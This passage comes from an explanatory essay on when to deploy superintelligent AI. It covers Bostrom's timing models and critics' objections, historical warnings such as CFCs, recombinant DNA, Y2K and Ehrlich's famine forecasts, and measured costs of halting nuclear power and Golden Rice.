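The rule also gives different answers for different people. Someone with 10 years to live has a yearly death rate of about 10 per cent, so in the earlier example he should want to launch at once. Someone with 60 years to live should want to wait almost seven years. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off, as some theories of justice do, would usually favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

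### Hurrying first and pausing later

In another version, Bostrom distinguishes the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system and get its help.

In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. It falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, after which progress slows. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to benefit from the quick progress. If people could also bring AGI forward, they should build it immediately and then still pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

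By Bostrom's figures, skipping the first five years would raise the risk at launch from about 20 per cent to about 26 per cent. He accepts this because so many people would otherwise die during those years. His advice to hurry also depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than demonstrates. It seems plausible that engineers learn more from a real system than from theory, but a system more capable than its examiners might be harder to examine.

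Bostrom adds a version in which developers test the system repeatedly during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. This is another case of option value, and it improves the outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though sometimes by very little. In some scenarios, testing leads to an earlier launch on average because good results let developers go ahead sooner.

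He is much less confident about pauses in practice and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. If people pause too early and find it pointless, they may refuse to pause when it would help. If they ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to the people who gave it.

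These are real dangers, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and someone could list just as many ways hurrying could go wrong. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who find a pause too drastic.

He prefers a pause by the leading developer, which can use its lead to take extra precautions and resume work when a rival catches up. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself. But he says any current lead is only a few months, much shorter than the 1.3 years in the example. A 1.3-year pause would need a government order or an international agreement, and most of his fourteen problems concern those. Governments would also have to prepare for it while developers were rushing towards AGI.

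### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, though a surgeon would explain the risks and let the patient decide. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

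A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient, whoever that turns out to be, presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can help him make it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's worry that a few executives could act on the result without asking anyone.

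Others objected to the use of averages. Suppose superintelligence gives one person in ten a life expectancy of 1,400 years and leaves everyone else with 40. The average rises to 176 years, and the acceptable risk is still 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years. Bostrom discusses how age, health and poverty affect the best launch date, but not how people would share the benefits.

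One commenter also pointed out that the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Bostrom replied that he had not meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The later models also treat the two kinds of loss the same, though at lower levels of risk.

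Bostrom's fullest reply is that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete morality. He regards it as one component of a more complicated view and thinks its implications are worth working out. The paper also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will still take from the paper. He is partly right, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

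That omission matters because even a modest concern for future people changes the results. The commenter who rebuilt the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

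### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for patience, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that if humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every second of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But the opportunity will last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years uses up only 1 per cent of one billion years. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

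Even then, he added that speed matters much more to anyone who counts only existing people. So the two papers are consistent, and the difference between waiting eight months and waiting for millennia comes mainly from whether future people are counted too.

The timing rule gives the same contrast if *m* is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Ordinary deaths no longer count as a reason to hurry, because new generations replace the people who die. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, people should wait until the risk from launching falls to about 0.5 per cent instead of 11 per cent, which takes about 20 years instead of five.

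Binder analyses this version of the problem in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, since a safe superintelligence could also protect people from engineered diseases and nuclear war. He also worries that selfish people would accept still larger risks, for the reason shown in Bostrom's later model. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the other dangers combined, and to increase it otherwise.

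The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run even if it increases the danger at first. People may already have technologies that could destroy them but not yet be rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period. Richer people would also spend more on safety because, as in Jones's model, they value survival more relative to consumption.

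Suppose the world has a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of destroying itself until it becomes rich enough to remove the danger. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent, and if faster growth halves the time, the risk falls to about 5 per cent. Faster growth reduces risk in this way when a danger lasts as long as people remain at a certain level of technology, as with a standing arsenal of nuclear weapons. It doesn't reduce a one-off danger from introducing a new technology, because people face that danger however quickly they reach the technology, and it increases the danger if they have less time to prepare.

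Superintelligence looks more like the second kind of danger, and Bostrom models it that way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore better evidence against slowing growth in general than against slowing AI. Their argument about safety spending also assumes that the people in charge respond sensibly to greater wealth, and a company that bears only part of the harm may not.

The philosopher Toby Ord questions the value of speed itself in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose that a year of life today has a value of 1, and that this will rise to 100 by the time humanity ends. If people bring all future progress forward by a year, they skip a year worth 1. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of a natural disaster, they also gain an extra year worth about 100. But if technology causes the end, and faster progress brings it a year earlier, they only lose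 the year they skipped.

Since nobody knows which is closer to the truth, Ord thinks the usual case for speeding up progress is much weaker than it looks. Slowing down could still be wrong, because a delay that postponed the benefits but not humanity's end would be a serious loss. The argument supports speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, as in differential technological development. It also weakens RWallace's fear of stagnation, because faster progress helps humanity escape the ageing sun only if progress doesn't destroy humanity first.

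| Model | Main assumption | Verdict on delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones 2024, γ = 1** | Extra wealth keeps its appeal | Use AI for decades, despite a one in three risk |
| **Jones 2024, γ = 2 or 3** | Extra wealth soon loses its appeal | Stop within a few years, at a risk of 2 to 4% |
| **Jones 2024, halved death rate** | AI also lengthens lives | Accept a risk of about 25% |
| **Jones 2025** | Money can make AI safer | Spend heavily on safety, with or without a delay |
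| **Houlden** | Growth continues without AI, and pausing can improve safety | Waiting is more attractive than in Jones's model |
| **Bostrom, now or never** | Only existing people count, and they could live 1,400 more years | Launch if the risk is below 97% |
| **Bostrom, timing** | Safety improves while people keep dying | Usually wait months or a few years, longer if the risk is very high |
| **Bostrom 2003** | All possible future lives count | Accept even a very long delay if it reduces the risk of extinction |
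| **Binder** | Superintelligence protects humanity from other dangers | Wait until the risk is low, perhaps a few per cent |
| **Trammell and Aschenbrenner** | The danger lasts until people are rich enough to remove it | Slowing general growth may increase the total risk |
| **Ord** | Nobody knows whether faster progress brings humanity's end closer | No general verdict, so change which technologies come first |

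## Historical cases: how past warnings turned out

The growth models take the risk of catastrophe as given. Many people judge how large that risk is by looking at the record of past warnings. A new warning seems to deserve less weight if most earlier ones came to nothing, and more if people usually ignored the ones that came true.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The best-known collection of cases is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, an arm of the European Union. The first volume (2001) has 14 case studies, on subjects including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. In almost all of them, the hazard was real and action came too late. According to the volume's last chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, many years or decades often passed between the discovery of a problem and effective action, and in some cases more than a century. The second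 volume (2013) has 20 case studies, according to the research institute IISD (2013), and includes lead in petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

These books are good evidence that people ignore sound warnings, but they can't show how often, because an editorial team and its advisers chose the topics. The advisers included members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. The European Environment Agency's sympathies are also fairly clear, since *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter by the agency, attributes much of the opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests.

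The editors of the first volume did look for false alarms, inviting industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but found none suitable. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of that volume, asks how anyone could have recognised a false alarm. For example, companies may abandon a drug after a worrying early test, and then nobody learns whether it would have been safe.

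For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that other writers had called overregulation and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list divides like this:

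| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk was real** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Scientists have not settled the question** | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| **Regulators never acted** | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| **The critics considered only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk would have increased another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

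The four false alarms were all American. Regulators required a cancer label on saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. They held back food irradiation for years after early animal studies whose findings later reviews did not support. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a blight that turned out much milder than the previous year's. In 1976 it vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

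Of these warnings, the one about swine flu led to the most harm, through the vaccination campaign that followed. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have left officials some room to decide later, but his colleagues feared that distribution would take too long.

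Of the four cases, only saccharin and irradiation involved restraining a technology that turned out to be safe. In the other two, fear led to more vaccine in one case and more corn in the other.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count doesn't support this. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. The result therefore measures how reliable those critics are rather than how often regulators overreact. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms rises from one in 22 to one in eight.

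Even that may be too low. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the journal article behind the chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling highly uncertain risks real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The standard for a false alarm is also very hard to meet. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

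The audit also leaves out alarms that did harm without any regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. By 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in England and Wales. Excluding this case makes sense in an audit of regulators, but not in an assessment of whether warnings are useful.

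Hansen and Tickner admit that their categories are partly subjective, and they publish their full list of supposed false alarms so that others can check it. The list includes some embarrassing mistakes by the critics, such as a 1994 book's claim that the destruction of the ozone layer was a false alarm.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They had no measurements of damage, but they reasoned that CFCs were too stable to break down near the ground and would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

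The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted a hole there, and the European Environment Agency describes its discovery as a lucky result of research done for another purpose. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and later agreed to end it. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the late 1990s, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone to recover in the 2060s.

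A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that replacing the chemicals would cost the world $235 billion by 2060. It put the benefits to fishing, farming and building materials at $459 billion, before counting any cases of skin cancer prevented.

The catastrophe did not happen, either because the warning was a false alarm or because people acted on it. There is only one atmosphere, so researchers cannot observe what would have happened without action. Instead, they simulate a "world avoided". Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known of these studies in 2009. They used a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and winds, and let production of CFCs and similar chemicals grow by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had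 more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

The simulation is strong evidence that the danger was real, because the chemistry behind it also explains the ozone losses that scientists have measured. It is weaker evidence of the 1974 warning's value, because it assumes that production would have kept growing for decades while the ozone disappeared. The hole found in 1985 would probably have alarmed people even if Molina and Rowland had never published. Their warning led to the early spray bans, and it meant that chemists already had a likely cause in mind when the hole appeared.

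A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues, which depends less on guesses about the distant future, estimated that without the Montreal Protocol the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

People acted on the warning about CFCs and so largely prevented the harm it predicted. The case supports restricting a dangerous product when substitutes can be made, as chemical companies were able to do here. It offers much less support for slowing technology in general, since people did not have to give up refrigeration.

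### The pause in recombinant DNA research

The warnings about recombinant DNA came from the researchers themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might carry cancer genes or antibiotic resistance out of the laboratory. They had identified a plausible way for harm to happen but had no evidence of any.

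In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. Most of the field carried on, so this was a pause rather than a moratorium, as historians usually call it. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the American government issued binding rules for the scientists it funded, and it began to relax them a few years later.

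Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research. That alone doesn't show that the fear was groundless, since the use of weakened bacteria might have prevented one. But in experiments published in 1979, a team at the National Institutes of Health tested the feared mechanism directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. Together with years of uneventful work, this suggests that the original alarm was mostly false.

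The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody has a good estimate of how much harm it did. The rules that followed caused more trouble. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a British military laboratory because the rules required strict containment. A rival group working with the new company Genentech used artificial DNA, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded first. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter.

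Even so, it is hard to call the pause a mistake. It was short and covered only a few experiments, and the scientists used it to decide what precautions they needed. It was also unusually easy to arrange, because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was yet selling a product.

### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s programmers, consultants, auditors and eventually governments warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic control, perhaps all at once. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives estimates that A$12 billion was spent on repairs in Australia, a figure Quiggin suspects is too high, and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

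Some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked, and others that they had been unnecessary. The two fullest accounts disagree, and neither writer was a neutral observer. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the danger before 2000. Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting, takes the opposite view in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

Quiggin's best evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official body for the Y2K bug did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious failures either. Quiggin also cites small American businesses, many of which were unprepared and reported few problems.

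One reply is that Italy had fewer computers and so less at risk. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Another reply is that Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. He answers that this can't be true if safety depended on checking every device, and that in any case Australia could have relied on other countries' repairs too.

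This second answer is only partly successful. A software company that corrects its product for American customers has usually corrected it for Italians too. The comparison therefore shows that much of the extra checking in Australia, Britain and America achieved little, but not what would have happened if nobody anywhere had made repairs.

Thomas has good evidence that some of the faults were real. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks in one of its factories to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. In December 1999 a fault in card machines delayed shoppers and thousands of retailers in Britain.

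Other examples he gives are less alarming than they first seem. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them used dates. About 4 per cent of those 83, or three controllers, had a fault. An aluminium smelter shut down on the last day of 1996 because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the failure damaged equipment. But staff at a sister plant heard about it in time to override the system by hand. This was an ordinary leap-year error, and the sister plant dealt with it much as Quiggin recommends.

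Quiggin recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing most systems only after they go wrong, while checking in advance the few that must never stop. He argues that people had enough evidence to choose this by mid-1999. The Gartner Group, a leading consultancy, had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000, even without further repairs.

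That estimate is too confident. If the true average had been one critical failure in 1999, there would still have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing none that year, and about two would have followed in 2000. The absence of critical failures in 1999 made a general collapse very unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a few serious failures.

Fixing systems only after they fail also requires someone to notice the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error for months.

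The warning was therefore right about much business software, where it led people to prevent the failures it predicted, but wrong about lifts, vehicles and the collapse of society. Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted, and the comparison with Italy makes that likely.

Thomas also explains why sensible organisations overspent. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and a lot of blame if something did, while one who recommended checking everything was safe either way, because he could attribute a quiet new year to his own work. Thomas reports that some suppliers took advantage of this by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

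Neither the Australian nor the American government later compared the costs of its programme with the benefits. The Hansen and Tickner audit doesn't include the bug, although the European Environment Agency had considered it for future study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had just suffered two disastrous harvests.

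Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, perhaps a hundredth of the number Ehrlich predicted. Many of them died in countries suffering from war or brutal government, such as Cambodia. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, mainly because farmers planted new, short-stemmed varieties.

It is hard to credit Ehrlich's warning with preventing the famine he predicted. Norman Borlaug had begun breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed by 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out. An older fear of hunger deserves some of the credit, because it helped persuade foundations to pay for Borlaug's work. Smaller families couldn't have prevented a famine in the 1970s either, because they reduce the number of people to feed only slowly. Ehrlich had also said that no emergency programme could prevent mass starvation,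 so a successful programme would have proved him wrong even if his warning had prompted it.

Some of the remedies he supported were cruel. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children. During the state of emergency Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, Indian officials used force and threats to get people sterilised, and some withheld pay, licences or ration cards from those who refused. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

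Ehrlich was not solely responsible for this. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and Gandhi had suspended civil liberties for her own reasons. But foreign lenders and governments had pressed India to reduce its birth rate, and the prospect of mass starvation made coercion seem merciful. Ehrlich also endorsed a plan to stop sending food to countries judged beyond saving, and the plan listed India among them. If donors had followed that advice, the warning could have helped cause the famine it predicted.

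The four cases fit the earlier definitions only roughly:

| Warning | How we can judge what would have happened otherwise | Likeliest verdict | Main cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Models of the atmosphere | Self-defeating prophecy | About $235 billion, for larger benefits |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Direct tests of the feared mechanism | Mostly a false alarm | A short pause, then several years of strict rules |
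| **Year-2000 bug** | Countries and firms that did little | Part self-defeating prophecy, part false alarm | Up to $500 billion, much of it wasted |
| **Famine** | The dates of the new wheat and the book | False alarm | Forced sterilisation, though the book was only one influence |

### Promises of free atomic power

People who mock Ehrlich seldom mention the optimists of the same period, whose forecasts were just as bad. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, published the visions of family rockets and a classless society that Brown and Duguid quote. He thought a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. He conceded that none of this had been worked out, but called the remaining difficulties "difficulties of detail". A book published in 1945 predicted that manufacturers would replace America's 30 million cars with atomic ones in a few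 years. As late as 1974, experts forecast that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was about 100.

Ehrlich and the atomic enthusiasts made much the same mistake of extending one trend and assuming that nothing else would change. Ehrlich left out how farmers and plant breeders would respond to a food shortage, and the nuclear experts overlooked the effect of lenders, protesters and competing fuels on their plans. Brown and Duguid add that people rarely predict the explosive growth that does happen, such as the spread of the World Wide Web.

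Optimists have a poor record of prediction too, so anyone who dismisses a new warning because Ehrlich was wrong should also dismiss a new promise because Langer was wrong.

### Past doomsayers were wrong

People often argue against warnings of catastrophe by pointing out that the world has survived many predictions of its end. This record is a good reason to distrust someone who offers nothing but confidence, and it should lower our estimate of how often such warnings are right. But the argument is weaker than it looks, partly because we remember only some of the warnings.

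Ehrlich's forecast is famous because it failed so badly. Few people now think about CFCs, because governments heeded the warning and the problem went away. A list of notorious predictions will therefore contain too many false alarms. The European Environment Agency's volumes have the opposite bias, because their editors looked for warnings that people should have heeded. Averaging the two would not give the true rate of false alarms, since nobody knows how many warnings are missing from both.

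The answer also depends on which past cases we compare with the new one. Suppose a virologist warns that an engineered virus could escape from a laboratory and kill most of humanity. Her warning belongs with a long series of failed doomsday predictions, many of them religious. But it is also a warning about a laboratory leak, and some of those have been right. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham killed a photographer who worked in the same building. Because the virologist is warning about her own field, her warning also resembles the one that led to Asilomar. Each comparison suggests a different probability that she is right, and we can't tell from history which comparison to use. It is probably best to use several, and to give most weight to cases that share the feared mechanism.

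Even if every past warning has proved false, the next one could still come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. If 30 past warnings of extinction all proved false, the rule gives the next one a 1/32 chance of coming true, or about 3 per cent. The rule is crude, and it treats all the warnings as equally credible. But most people would take a 3 per cent chance of extinction seriously.

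The record of extinction warnings can contain only false alarms, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with people who ignore ten warnings of extinction. If each warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, people survive on only about 349 planets, and all of them look back on ten false alarms. If each warning has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, people survive on about 990 planets, and they also look back on ten false alarms.

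Some philosophers say that survival is evidence of low risk, because it is more likely when the risk is low. Others say that it is not evidence either way, because the survivors could not have observed anything else. In this example, the survivors can't dismiss the eleventh warning on either view. Suppose a survivor began by thinking the two rates equally likely. If survival counts as evidence, the probability he gives to the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent; otherwise it stays at 50 per cent.

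This difficulty applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. People can still count the smaller accidents and near misses that a dangerous technology would probably produce first. Decades of wide use without any are real evidence that a technology is safe, but much weaker evidence if the danger would appear only once the technology became far more powerful.

Case histories are more useful for judging a particular warning than for estimating how often warnings are right. They suggest three questions. Can anyone test the feared mechanism on a small scale, as the biologists did with mice? Would people notice a failure in time to repair it, as they did with most of the year-2000 faults but not in Sheffield? Could the harm be undone? The European Environment Agency points out that chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new, long-lasting and bound to spread everywhere, so any problem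 would take many years to go away. That was a reason to study them carefully even before anyone suspected that they could damage the ozone layer.

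## Measured costs of slowing or stopping a technology

Researchers have estimated how much people lost by heeding warnings about a few technologies, mainly nuclear power, genetically modified rice and new drugs. Case histories may record that people heeded a warning without measuring the loss.

Researchers use two methods to measure the losses from slowing or stopping a technology. The first compares places or periods in which people held back with others in which they didn't. If two cities have similar death rates until one closes its power station, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the closure, unless something else changed in only one of them. The second models the benefits people went without, by multiplying the estimated amount of the technology they would have used by the good that each unit does. This works even if the whole world held back, but the result depends on a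 guess about what people would otherwise have done.

### Closing nuclear plants

Japan stopped all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. As power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, household electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and about 15 per cent in others. Prices rose unevenly largely because some regions had relied much more on nuclear power. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these differences to estimate how higher prices affected deaths in 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014.

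The study found that a 10 per cent price rise led households to use about 3 per cent less electricity, and the response was clearest in winter. Most homes in the 21 cities studied use electricity for heating. In freezing weather, deaths rose more where electricity had become more expensive, while in milder weather the price made no clear difference. The study put the total at 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. This is unusually direct evidence for Wildavsky's argument that wealth brings safety.

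In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an early version of the study, Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They repeat this in the revised paper, but it depends on an extrapolation. They measured 1,280 deaths from the shutdown in 21 cities. By their figures, the accident's toll is slightly higher, since the evacuation led to 1,232 deaths and radiation may eventually cause another 130. They get more than 4,500 deaths from the shutdown by scaling up from those cities, which have 28 per cent of Japan's population, to the whole country. That assumes people elsewhere have the same weather and respond to prices in the same way.

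World oil prices also peaked in 2012 and affected some regions more than others, so the shutdown may not explain the whole price increase. The study also leaves out the smoke from burning extra fossil fuel and any accident the shutdown prevented.

Most of the estimated harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out came from air pollution. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2023. For *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a computer model on hourly records to predict each power plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices and the amount of wind and solar power. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the closures.

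By their estimate, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year up to 2017. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value of those lives. It changes a good deal with the assumptions, as their own tests and some simple arithmetic with their figures show:

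| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| **Main estimate** | $12.2 billion |
| **The closures also sped up wind and solar power** | $10.4 billion |
| **Nuclear accidents and waste cost ten times as much** | About $10.4 billion |
| **Pollution deaths come from air monitors near the plants** | About $7.8 billion |
| **Preventing a death is worth $3 million instead of $7.9 million** | $6.4 billion |

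The version published in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This is the better figure to use because it rests on more data, running to 2019, as Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 24,000 deaths to the whole phase-out. All such death tolls are model estimates, because doctors cannot trace an individual death to a particular power plant.

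Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely a major accident would have to be for the closures to be worthwhile. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run until 2032. At $12 billion a year, the closures would then cost about $250 billion in all. The Fukushima accident may have cost up to $750 billion, so the chance of a similar one in Germany would have to be about one in three.

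One estimate gives the world's reactors an even chance of producing an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors, so its own chance over 21 years is 1 per cent or less. With the lower costs in the published version of the paper, the chance needed to justify Germany's reactor closures falls to roughly 10 to 25 per cent, still far above that estimate. On the figures most favourable to the closures, the risk of an accident ten times as costly as Fukushima could make them worthwhile, but such an accident would cost nearly twice Germany's annual output. The policy therefore looks like a mistake even to someone who gives the worst case considerable extra weight.

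In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) asked how many more people would have died if the world had never used nuclear power. They multiplied the electricity that reactors produced from 1971 to 2009 by the number of deaths that coal and gas cause per unit of electricity, then subtracted the deaths from nuclear power. They estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused 4,900. The death rates for coal and gas could be about four times higher or lower than they assumed, so nuclear power could have prevented anywhere from under half a million to over seven million deaths.

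The estimate also assumes that coal would have replaced about 95 per cent of the nuclear electricity. Gas kills about a tenth as many people as coal per unit of electricity, so replacing more of the reactors with gas would have caused far fewer deaths. Kharecha and Hansen reply that most of the reactors date from before 1990, when power companies could not yet buy efficient gas plants. Their reply is convincing for the past but less so for their forecasts up to 2050, because wind and solar power can now replace some of the coal.

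In *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"* (2013), Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues objected that renewable energy and efficiency could do more in the near term, that nuclear power was expensive and unsuitable for developing countries, that it helped nuclear weapons spread, and that the estimates of cancer deaths were flawed. In *Response to Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen pointed out that they had assumed even small doses of radiation cause some cancers. Even if nuclear power had killed 100 times as many people as they calculated, it would still have prevented about 1.35 million deaths on balance.

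The objection about weapons is harder to dismiss. Kharecha and Hansen leave out deaths from nuclear weapons because nobody can meaningfully estimate them. The omission is reasonable in a study of air pollution, but their total therefore excludes the catastrophe that many opponents of nuclear power feared most.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but by 2014 no country had introduced it. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

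They also used a model of option value to work backwards from the delay, estimating how large the drawbacks of Golden Rice would have to seem for a government to think waiting worthwhile. The result was about $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's influence. But a government may also delay because it is indifferent to poor children, or because nobody has yet offered it a crop that farmers would want to grow.

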